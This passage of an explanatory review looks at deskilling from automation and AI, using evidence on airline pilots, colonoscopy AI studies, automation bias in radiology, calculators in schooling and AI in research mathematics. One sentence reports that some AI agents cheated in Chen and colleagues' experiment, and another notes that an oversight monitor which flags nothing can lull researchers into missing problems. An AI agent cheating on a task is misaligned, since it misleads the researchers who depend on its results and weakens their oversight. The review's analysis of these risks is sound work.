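
The accident resembles Casner's last test, and faded skill may have played a part. An internal Air France safety review had found that some long-haul pilots had poor flying skills. But the BEA's main finding about skill was that the two copilots had never been trained in flight to fly by hand at high altitude, or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, where they knew the warning was coming. So they mostly lacked skills they had never learned, rather than ones they had lost. Automation still played a part, because pilots hardly ever fly by hand at cruising altitude and so have no chance to learn these skills on the job.

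The instruments also misled the crew. The flight director's crossbars disappeared and came back several times, and at times they indicated that the pilot should raise the nose, which is the wrong response to a stall. The stall warning was designed to stop when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it stopped and restarted while the aircraft was stalling. The captain had also gone to rest without clearly saying which copilot was in charge. A crew with fresher skills might have coped with all this, but the report doesn't show how likely that was.

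The BEA also compared 17 other events in which crews had faced similar conditions. Those crews also rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and many doubted the stall warning, but they survived. Failing to diagnose the fault therefore seems to have been common, and was not enough alone to bring down an aircraft. Flight 447 probably differed in how the pilots handled the aircraft, above all in the sharp pull on the controls. Some of the other crews said they had dealt with pitch and power first.

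Flight 447 complicates the idea that pilots can count on keeping their hand-flying skills. Casner and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for pilots who had never mastered those skills, and the copilots of flight 447 had never mastered flying by hand at high altitude. According to the BEA, losing control of the aircraft also kept them from working out what was wrong. Bainbridge had warned of a similar problem with clumsy corrections in industrial plants.

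### Skill loss and the safety record

A single accident can't show how often lost skills cause crashes. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) identifies 73 cases from 2010 to 2024 in which crews of commercial passenger jets lost control in flight. In 41 of them, the reports cited poor manual flying, late recognition of what the aircraft was doing or wrong control inputs. Any of these can also happen to a pilot whose skills have not declined. Leonidov acknowledges that the effect of skill loss on accident rates is difficult to isolate.

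The safety reports that Leonidov used cover about 450 million flight hours, so even if skill loss had caused all 41 cases, that would be one case per 11 million hours. Such accidents are unusually deadly, though. Between 2012 and 2016, loss of control accounted for about 3% of aviation accidents and incidents but nearly a third of fatal accidents, and loss-of-control accidents killed 949 people.

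Flying has meanwhile become much safer, as Strauch's account of the fall in US airline accidents shows. Accident rates measure how well pilots and automation perform together, which probably improved while pilots' unassisted performance got worse. Weaker hand-flying therefore doesn't necessarily make an automated system more dangerous overall. But we can't conclude that the lost skills were worthless, because nobody knows how many accidents there would have been if pilots had kept them.

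Researchers still know little about how quickly airline pilots' cognitive skills fade. Leonidov bases a practice schedule partly on the claim that Casner's pilots lost about 30% of these skills over four months without practice. Casner and colleagues reported no such figure and couldn't have, because their pilots were still flying and took the test only once. A useful estimate would require testing the same pilots repeatedly over several years with the automation off. Airlines are the obvious organisations to do this, but some don't know how well their pilots fly by hand now. Halldale reported that when Advani's company surveyed the training managers and chief pilots of 23 airlines, 30% admitted to having only limited knowledge of their pilots' hand-flying skills.

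## Do doctors who use AI become worse without it?

They may, but the evidence conflicts. Experienced doctors in Poland found precancerous growths in fewer of their unassisted colonoscopies after their clinics introduced AI, while studies in Japan and Norway found no such decline. All three studies followed doctors over time, whereas most studies of airline pilots tested them only once.

### Adenoma detection rate

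In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the lining of the large bowel with a camera, looking mainly for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer if they aren't removed. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

Patients of doctors with high adenoma detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so hospitals use the rate to judge how well doctors perform colonoscopies. But the rate also depends on how many of a doctor's patients have adenomas. A doctor who mostly sees people in their seventies will have a higher rate than an equally skilled colleague who mostly sees people in their forties, because adenomas are more common in older people.

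The AI in these studies, called computer-aided detection, analyses the live video and marks suspected growths on the screen. The doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove.

### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. After that, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with AI-off colonoscopies from roughly the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre, when the doctors were getting used to the system.

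Before the doctors began using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, when they worked with the AI off, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be quite small.

The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This fall was not statistically significant, but that is a poor reason to doubt the main result, because both measures fell by about a fifth. The count is noisier because a few patients have many adenomas, so the same relative fall is harder to distinguish from chance. Patients with at least one adenoma had 1.9 on average in both periods.

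### Did the patients change?

Nobody randomised patients between the two periods, so the doctors may have found fewer adenomas in the second period because those patients had fewer. Some differences between the groups would have raised the detection rate in the second period, and others would have lowered it.

Men made up 38% of patients before and 45% after. The doctors found adenomas in about 30% of men and 23% of women, so this change should have raised the later detection rate by roughly half a percentage point. But the median age fell from 62 to 59, so the share of patients aged 60 or over must have fallen by at least four points. The doctors found adenomas in 36% of these older patients and only 15% of younger ones, so the change in age should have lowered the later rate by about a point or more. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the rate fell even though more of the later patients were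 men and more had sedation, both of which usually raise it. Sedation made little difference in their own data, however, and they don't mention in this argument that the later patients were also younger.

Sex and age therefore roughly cancel out, and adjusting for both left the estimated effect almost unchanged. Differences in why patients were examined are harder to account for. Fewer of the later patients came because of a positive test for blood in the stool, which probably lowered the detection rate, while more came for surveillance, which probably raised it. But the reason was unknown for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones, and the statistical adjustment separated only patients with alarm symptoms, such as bleeding, from everyone else. Detection still fell within all five categories of reason, although none of these falls was statistically significant alone.

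Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. If the patients from the waiting lists were at lower risk, they would have lowered the detection rate. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary by a Stanford gastroenterologist, considers such differences between patients a major concern. Zhou also notes that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could affect how much they found.

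The detection rate on days when the AI was on is a more telling clue, at only 25.3%. In earlier randomised trials, such systems raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. If the patients had stayed the same and the doctors had only become worse at working alone, we would expect the AI to offset most of the loss or more than all of it. But the doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier, although chance could explain that difference. Perhaps this AI added little for these doctors, or they were looking less carefully even when it was on. It is at least as likely that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

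The fall was also uneven. The rates after AI in this table follow from the totals that Budzyń and colleagues published for each centre.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, with it switched off | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The two centres with the highest rates account for most of the fall. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the others had less room to get worse, but acknowledge that the difference could be regression to the mean, in which a more ordinary run tends to follow an unusually good one. Regression can explain why the best centres fell furthest, but it doesn't easily explain the fall in the overall rate, since nobody chose the four centres for their good results that autumn.

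### Lost skill or less attention?

Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months seems too short for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill. Skills decay when people stop practising, and these doctors had hardly stopped. They did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period without AI, compared with 795 in the first.

A change in attention or effort fits better. A doctor who gets used to a box appearing around each growth may start to wait for it, and keep waiting when the AI is off. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without AI. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the AI was on. That only partly supports the idea, because the experiment doesn't show that people's eyes still move less once the AI is off. The Polish study recorded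 neither eye movements nor inspection times. Research on pilots' cognitive skills has the same problem, since it can be hard to tell whether a pilot has lost a skill or isn't paying attention.

Patients are no better off if the cause is inattention rather than lost skill, but the remedy would be different. More practice won't help doctors who can already recognise an adenoma but aren't looking hard enough.

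In letters to the journal, other doctors disagreed about what the fall meant. Levartovsky and Kopylov worried that doctors were starting to look for AI markings instead of growths, and that trainees might never learn to search properly. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the change "skill reallocation". They argued that doctors who leave some of the spotting to AI can put more effort into exposing the whole lining and judging which growths matter. This is possible, but the Polish study didn't measure what doctors did with any attention they saved. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed the same, which might mean that doctors missed mainly the less dangerous growths, but there were too few advanced adenomas to tell. Replying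 to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called their own work "hypothesis-generating".

### No decline in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese hospital for three years. The hospital installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers then matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it. They matched patients on age, sex, reason for examination and how well the bowel had been cleaned, according to an earlier conference abstract on the same study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025). Doctors found adenomas in 40.5% of the patients they examined with AI and 32.4% of those they examined without it.

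The researchers looked for skill loss by tracking unassisted colonoscopies in blocks of 50, using a running score that shows whether detection stayed above or below a set standard. Doctors whose detection rate was at least 25% before they began using AI got better at working without it, while those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

These doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, so if alternating makes people inattentive, it should have done so here too. But the study has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Doctors may improve with experience over three years, which could hide a loss caused by the AI. The matching made patients in the two kinds of room similar, but it didn't ensure that patients in 2023 resembled those in 2021. The Polish study has the same weakness over a much shorter period.

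An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called the result reassuring but noted that it came from a single hospital and that the research team included developers of the AI. The editorial also contrasted the result with the decline found in Poland, which it mistakenly said occurred mostly among less experienced doctors. All 19 doctors in the Polish study were experienced.

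### A dispute about missed cancers

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter about the Japanese study, Henry and East (2026) noted that doctors had found more of the dangerous growths without AI. The rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high in the unassisted group. They suggested that AI might distract doctors from serious growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones.

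In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers pointed out that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it. The cancers averaged about two centimetres across, a size at which AI should make little difference. The researchers therefore thought the two groups of patients had probably differed in some way the matching missed.

The reply's percentages for high-grade adenomas, the kind closest to becoming cancer, don't match its counts. The percentages are 4.6% of patients without AI and 3.0% with it, but the counts are 79 and 72. With 2,356 patients in each group, those counts come to 3.4% and 3.1%, which are nearly the same. The 31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it come to 1.3% and 0.7%, so the cancer rate is still about twice as high without AI.

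Experienced doctors do seem unlikely to overlook a two-centimetre cancer because of a box around something else. But if the researchers are right that the matched groups differed enough to double the cancer rate, other comparisons between those groups become less trustworthy, including the one that showed a benefit from AI. The dispute is about how well doctors perform while using AI, so settling it either way would provide little evidence about whether they lose skill.

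### Taking the AI away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that comes closer to testing whether a loss lasts. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one growth of five millimetres or more.

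| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the results are still consistent with a fall of up to about five percentage points, so the trial makes a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely but can't rule out a smaller one. The measure also excludes the smallest growths, so detection of those may have declined unnoticed.

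The results for inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret. Their final phase came about 17 months after their first, on average, and they may have learned enough in that time to cancel out some harm from the AI. Three of the seven also performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the final phase. The trial had no comparison group working without AI over the same months to show how much doctors improve anyway.

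Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect might fade once people no longer expect help. This would fit a change in attention better than a lasting loss of skill. But the Japanese doctors were also still using AI, and they didn't decline. A simpler explanation for all three results is that the Polish fall came at least partly from a change in patients. (The studies don't come from rival camps. Yuichi Mori, a gastroenterology researcher, worked on both the Polish and Norwegian ones, and thinks that more studies are needed to confirm the effect, according to the article in Scientific American.)

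There is even less evidence about doctors who learn with AI from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. We would expect the opposite if AI had kept them from developing their skills. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could account for the difference.

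### The US Veterans study

A much larger study found a clear benefit from AI but didn't test whether doctors lose skill. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly selected US Veterans hospitals and clinics that received AI with 97 that did not, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others.

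These figures measure how well doctors and the AI perform together. If a doctor's unassisted rate had dropped from 51% to 45% during the study, but the AI raised it to 55%, the study would record an improvement of four points. Dominitz and colleagues say that the effect on doctors' own skills is still unknown. According to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), an editorial published with the study warned that AI could be a crutch for trainees, hiding gaps in their skills until they have to work without it. In a survey of 124 of the participating doctors, a quarter worried about relying on the AI too much, according to *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026).

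In the Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues suspected that randomised trials had exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in those trials might already have become worse at working without it. The Veterans study helps test this because its comparison sites had no AI, so their doctors could not have become worse from using it there. The sites with AI still gained almost five points relative to those sites. This is less than the eight points in earlier trials, so those trials may have exaggerated the benefit somewhat, but most of it appears to be real.

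### Following bad advice

Doctors can also do worse because they follow an AI that is wrong. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's advice and disregard evidence against it. It is easy to confuse with skill loss, which researchers measure by switching the AI off and comparing people's performance with how they did before they used it. To measure automation bias, they leave the AI on and look at cases it gets wrong.

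Radiology has produced good evidence of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 46% of mammograms correctly, down from 82%, and inexperienced ones rated 20% correctly, down from 80%. The experimenters made nearly a third of the test suggestions wrong, far more than a clinical system would get wrong, so these numbers don't show how often radiologists are misled in practice.

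An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten British breast-screening readers examine 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). Eye tracking showed that they also looked at fewer points, and for slightly less time. When the AI flagged something harmless, they did better than they had alone. They seem to have trusted the AI more when it flagged nothing than when it flagged something. An alignment researcher could likewise miss problems in 300 transcripts because a monitoring agent had flagged nothing in them.

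The readers had a median of 14 years' experience and had found many of the same cancers by themselves six weeks earlier, so they probably still had the skill and didn't use it. Knowing about AI's weaknesses may not be enough to prevent this. Sánchez describes a trial in which all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, but those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

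Doctors can also fail to benefit from correct advice. In another trial in Sánchez's review, 50 physicians scored 76% on difficult diagnoses with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can quickly check an area that AI has boxed on a colonoscopy screen, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Colonoscopy may therefore be a fairly easy case for human supervision. The trial didn't test this explanation, but it is close to Bainbridge's argument about supervising a computer that performs better than its supervisor.

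Research on other specialties has not yet shown whether doctors lose skill. Sánchez searched the literature in the summer of 2026 and found only one direct study of unassisted performance after using AI, the Polish one, but missed the studies from Japan and Norway. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, found no direct evidence of deskilling among them.

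In pathology, *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (2026) describes a trial of AI at three English hospitals. In one part, pathologists made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and then changed the diagnosis or the cancer's grade for 21 of 386 patients. This result also concerns how doctors perform with AI. But pathologists who work in this order keep making unassisted diagnoses and leave a record of them. A hospital could compare those first diagnoses with a reliable reference over several years to find out whether its pathologists were getting worse.

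## Did calculators and computer algebra weaken mathematical understanding?

More than 120 studies have compared the test scores of pupils who used calculators in class with those of pupils who learned the same material without them, according to a 2016 Brookings paper by Tom Loveless. On the whole, calculators did not harm pupils' ability to calculate on paper and had little effect on their understanding. But the pupils were generally still learning to calculate by hand, so the results are weaker evidence about people who stop doing so.

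### What the calculator studies found

The best-known meta-analysis, published by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart in 1986, statistically pooled the results of 79 studies from 1969 to 1982, most of them on pupils in grades three to nine (roughly ages 8 to 15). Hembree and Dessart separated tests that the calculator group had to take without calculators from tests that allowed them.

| Pupils who had used calculators in class | Tested without a calculator | Tested with a calculator |
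|---|---|---|
| Low ability | No significant difference | Better at calculation and problem solving |
| Average ability | Better at both, but worse at calculation in fourth grade | Better at both |
| High ability | No significant difference | Better at problem solving only |

The right-hand column measures how well pupils and calculators perform together, so it would be odd if most pupils had not improved. The middle column measures unassisted performance. Average pupils outside fourth grade calculated better on paper after using calculators, which is more surprising. Perhaps they worked through more examples in the same time, or tried harder because they liked mathematics more. (Calculator users did have better attitudes to the subject.)

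Researchers usually report such results as effect sizes, which divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the spread of scores within the groups. Young, Gorumek and Hamilton (2018), in *Technology effectiveness in the mathematics classroom*, list an average effect of 0.64 for Hembree and Dessart. That would put the average calculator user ahead of about 74% of the comparison group. But this average uses 29 results, while Hembree and Dessart calculated more than 500, and the list doesn't separate tests with calculators from tests without them. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well these pupils could calculate without a calculator.

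Aimee Ellington pooled 54 later studies in 2003 and found a similar pattern. Pupils got better at calculation and problem solving when calculators were part of both the teaching and the test. When the test excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no harm.

These results are mostly about calculation, and understanding is harder to test. Hembree and Dessart found no significant effect on pupils' grasp of concepts. An earlier review of 34 studies, *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, also reported minimal support for conceptual benefits. A 1997 meta-analysis did find a benefit, but it used only nine results, compared with 39 in Hembree and Dessart's. Calculators probably had little effect on understanding either way.

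The best later synthesis is *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018), a review of evidence on pupils aged 7 to 14, written for an English education charity. They too concluded that calculators do not generally hinder arithmetic, and that they improve calculation when teachers build them into both lessons and tests. They advised that primary pupils should not use calculators every day, while secondary pupils should have more frequent access. The Nuffield Foundation's *New review of evidence of what works in maths teaching* also reports the advice to teach estimation.

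Estimation matters because a calculator computes whatever the pupil types, even if it is a mistake. Someone who wants 48 × 21 but enters 48 × 201 will get 9,648. A pupil who knows that 50 × 20 is 1,000 will see that something is wrong without working out the exact answer, 1,008.

### Why fourth grade might be different

Fourth-grade pupils, aged nine or ten, are still learning to multiply and divide large numbers, so using a calculator may prevent them from developing the skill. A 14-year-old who can already do this risks, at worst, losing some of that skill.

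This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Hembree and Dessart compared many combinations of grade, ability and type of test, so one bad result could be chance. The 1997 meta-analysis found that calculators helped in third grade and made no significant difference in grades four to six. If early use were the whole problem, third-graders should have done worse than fourth-graders. Research on the youngest pupils is also limited. Brookings points out that fewer than 20% of Ellington's studies included fourth grade or below, when children learn basic arithmetic. An opinion piece in Work Shift (2026) states that early calculator use significantly eroded mental calculation, but it doesn't name a study that found this.

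The way teachers used calculators may matter more than the age at which pupils started. Hembree and Dessart, as quoted by Young and colleagues, wrote that the pupils who improved used calculators "in concert with traditional mathematics instruction". A class might use calculators for word problems, for example, and still practise long division on paper. The studies are good evidence that calculators are harmless alongside this kind of practice, but they can't show what would happen if calculators replaced it. The use of research agents for coding is closer to replacement.

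### Calculator-free examinations

Schools also routinely test pupils without calculators, which gives pupils a reason to keep practising. In older US figures from NCES's *Calculators and Computers*, teachers let only 2% of fourth-graders use calculators in tests, compared with 34% of eighth-graders. In a 2009 survey, 66% of fourth-graders and 28% of eighth-graders said they never used one in a test or quiz. The questions differed, so the figures don't show a trend, but in both sets younger pupils were much more likely to have to work unaided.

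Some examinations test pupils both with and without a calculator. England's GCSE in mathematics, which pupils usually take at 16, has one paper without a calculator and two with one. Other examinations have dropped the calculator-free part. The SAT, an American university-entrance test, did so when it moved from paper to computer.

Schools can use calculator-free exams to find out what their pupils can do alone, which some airlines admit they don't know about their pilots. If every test allows calculators, a teacher may never find out that pupils can no longer multiply without one. Calculator-free exams also make unaided calculation part of what counts as success. But they can keep an obsolete skill alive simply because it is on the syllabus. Few adults need to do long division quickly, and an exam can't settle whether they should learn it.

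### What an integral hides

A computer algebra system goes further than a calculator by manipulating formulas symbolically, so it can solve an equation or find an integral and give the answer as a formula. Young and colleagues list an average effect of 0.38 on mathematics achievement from a 2008 meta-analysis of such systems. An effect of that size would put the average user ahead of about 65% of the comparison group. This figure also mixes different kinds of tests.

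Suppose a student wants the area under the curve *x*eˣ between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, written

∫₀¹ *x*eˣ d*x*.

To find it by hand, the student needs an antiderivative, a function whose derivative is *x*eˣ. One way is to start from the derivative of *x*eˣ itself, which the product rule gives as eˣ + *x*eˣ. This is what the student wants plus an unwanted eˣ. Since eˣ is its own derivative, subtracting it gets rid of the extra term, and the antiderivative is

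*x*eˣ − eˣ = (*x* − 1)eˣ.

At *x* = 1 this equals 0 and at *x* = 0 it equals −1, so the area is 0 − (−1) = 1.

The software prints only 1, so the student doesn't see the connection with the product rule or the decision about where to start. The software may not have used that method. A program can instead start from an answer of the form (*ax* + *b*)eˣ, differentiate it to get (*ax* + *a* + *b*)eˣ, and match the terms to find *a* = 1 and *b* = −1. This is quick and reliable, but a student who sees only the answer learns neither method.

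The student can still check the result. Differentiating (*x* − 1)eˣ gives eˣ + (*x* − 1)eˣ, which is *x*eˣ, so the antiderivative is right. This check is much easier than finding the antiderivative. A rough sketch also shows how large the area should be. The curve rises from 0 to about 2.72 and lies below the straight line between those points, so the area must be less than that of the triangle under the line, about 1.36. Its height halfway along is about 0.82, and because the curve bends upwards, the area must be more than that. An answer of 1 is within this range. A sign error that gave (*x* + 1)eˣ would have led to an answer of about 4.44, which is too large.

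These checks catch different mistakes. Differentiating −1/*x* confirms that it is an antiderivative of 1/*x*². But a student who uses it to find the area under the curve between −1 and 1 will get −2, which is impossible because the curve lies entirely above the axis. The method fails because the curve goes to infinity at zero. Good software will report this, but a student working from a printed antiderivative has to notice it, which requires some idea of what an integral means.

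Neither check shows whether the student chose the right integral. If someone walks to a shop and back, software can correctly integrate their velocity and get zero, which is their change in position. To find how far they walked, they would need to integrate their speed instead.

### Which should come first?

In 1988, the education researcher Kathleen Heid reported an experiment that reversed the usual order of a calculus course. For the first 12 weeks, two university classes (39 students in total) studied concepts, such as what a derivative shows about a graph, and used software for the routine manipulation. They spent only the last three weeks learning to do it by hand. A comparison class of 100 practised manipulation for all 15 weeks. Heid's students understood the concepts better and did almost as well on a final exam of routine skills.

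This suggests that much of the practice in a traditional course is unnecessary. It doesn't show that students can do without any practice, since Heid's students still had three weeks of it. They were also in smaller classes, which may have helped them understand the concepts. A final examination also can't show how they would have coped a year later in a course that assumed they could manipulate formulas fluently.

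In a 1990 paper, the Austrian mathematician Bruno Buchberger argued that whether students should still learn integration rules depends on what they are studying. While students are learning a topic, they should apply its methods by hand and understand why the methods work. He called this the white-box phase. Once they have mastered the topic, they can let software do that work as a black box and move on to something harder. The same student may treat integration as a white box this year and as a black box next year, when learning differential equations.

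Buchberger and Heid disagree about how soon students should use software, but perhaps less than it seems. For 12 weeks Heid taught what derivatives and integrals mean, and algebraic manipulation was only a means to that. Buchberger would allow software for anything students had already mastered, but Heid's students used it for calculus techniques they had not yet learned. Her results are a reason to doubt that students must always master a technique before using software for it, but not a reason to doubt that they should learn it eventually.

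### The case for fluency

Many mathematicians and parents have thought schools went too far. When the main US association of mathematics teachers called for less emphasis on basic skills, critics replied that arithmetic algorithms prepare children for more advanced topics, according to Brookings' *Computation skills, calculators, and achievement gaps*. They argued that children come to understand the structure of mathematics by mastering seemingly trivial operations such as long division. The association softened its language in its revised standards of 2000 and said pupils should calculate fluently with whole numbers by the end of fifth grade.

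A pupil who works out 1 ÷ 7 by long division can see why every fraction has a decimal that either stops or repeats. Each step leaves a remainder between 1 and 6, so a remainder must eventually come up again, and from then on the digits repeat. A calculator displays something like 0.1428571429, which looks like a decimal that stops.

John Saxon, a textbook author, made a more practical argument in the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*. He said he could find three-quarters of any number in his head because he had done it over and over, and he thought children who didn't develop this number sense at the right age would never recover. Saxon offered no evidence that the loss is permanent. But his argument fits pupils' need to estimate, since a pupil who has to think hard about 50 × 20 is unlikely to use it to check a calculator.

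Some experimental evidence suggests that practice and understanding support each other. In 2001, Bethany Rittle-Johnson and two co-authors studied fifth- and sixth-graders learning about decimal fractions. Children who began with a better grasp of the concepts improved more at the procedures, and those who improved more at the procedures also gained more understanding. This evidence is partly correlational, though, and children who learn one thing quickly may also learn the other quickly. The study also doesn't show how much practice is enough. Heid's three weeks of skills practice suggest that it may be a good deal less than the defenders of fluency want.

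### When the tools are safe

Calculators seem to have been safe mainly for pupils who had already learned the basics or were practising them at the same time. The results from Heid's students show that the basics need not include every routine technique, but the basics do include knowing what an operation means and roughly how large its answer should be.

The tools are also exact, or close enough for most purposes. A calculator that multiplies correctly today will do so tomorrow, so almost all mistakes come from the user pressing the wrong key or setting up the wrong problem. People who use an exact tool therefore only need to stay good at catching their own errors. Computer algebra systems do have bugs, but a user can often expose one by differentiating an integral the system returns or by checking an answer with a few numbers.

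The ease of such checks is probably as important as exactness. A student can differentiate an antiderivative in a minute even if they could never have found it. Alignment researchers rarely have a check like this. If an agent reports that a new training method has halved deception, no simple operation turns the result back into the question. Unlike a calculator, an agent may also cheat, as some did in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

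### Research mathematics

Mathematicians now face the same questions about research. An AI can write a proof in a formal language, and a separate program can verify each step. Many mathematicians think they are losing something, even though the output is exact and checking it takes little effort.

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI could solve major open problems in many fields, but objected that AI companies treat this as a benchmark, when solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because nobody could do it without new insight. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution until a student could learn it from a textbook.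 The medallists also choose problems for their students largely to develop the students' skills. If AI supplies the answer, the student may never do the work that would have developed those skills.

The declaration is an argument from experience, and the medallists did not measure whether anyone had lost any skill. Their worry about students has some support from a fellow medallist who refused to sign. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He wrote down the cubes and took the differences between them, then the differences between those:

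| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Second differences | 12, 18, 24 |
| Third differences | 6, 6 |

He found that repeated differences of cubes always end in a row of sixes, and that those of *n*th powers end in a row of *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. This didn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but it helped him understand difference sequences much better when his teachers later covered them. A child who had asked an AI about the theorem would have got a better answer but might well have missed this pattern. In a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, described AI as a powerful temptation for students who ought to be struggling with exercises. Kwon worried that students take the first solution they see and never look for another.

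Gowers did not sign the declaration, because he thinks it treats one attitude to mathematics as the right one. Some mathematicians solve problems mainly in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, tend to value understanding largely because it helps them solve problems. The skill of finding proofs is more central to why this second group does mathematics, so they may have more to lose from AI than the declaration suggests.

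Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, is far more welcoming of AI in mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Nguyen notes that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. In his view, formally verified AI proofs would add to the results people can use. He also compares problem-solving with finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge but is now done by GPS without anyone missing the work.

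Nguyen works for a company that builds these systems, but the point about borrowed theorems is good. It applies Buchberger's black box to research, and the same reasoning holds because a verified theorem is as reliable as a calculator. The comparison with longitude is weaker because a sailor needs only the position. A mathematician who reads a proof often wants to know what to try next, and a correct answer may not help with that.

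Buchberger's principle also assumes that somebody can teach the white-box phase. When an AI produces the first proof of a theorem, there may be no such person yet, and mathematicians have to work out afterwards why the theorem is true. The medallists doubt that AI's ideas will ever become part of mathematics without people willing to do this. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose response appears beside Nguyen's, blames mathematicians' own institutions for hiring and promoting people largely for their publications. A young mathematician who spends a year coming to understand a machine's proof may therefore have little to show an employer.

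## What happened when software took over engineering design and accounting calculations?

Engineers handed two different jobs to computers. Computer-aided design (CAD) software replaced drawing by hand, and analysis software took over the calculations that show whether a design is strong enough. Analysis software does arithmetic reliably, but its answers also depend on how well the engineer's model resembles the real structure. Engineers trusted such answers too much before a stadium roof collapsed in 1978 and a gas platform sank in 1991, but neither failure is good evidence that they had lost skill. An accounting firm provides better evidence, because its staff had to go back to doing a task by hand after seven years of leaving it to software.

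### Drafting software and designers' thinking

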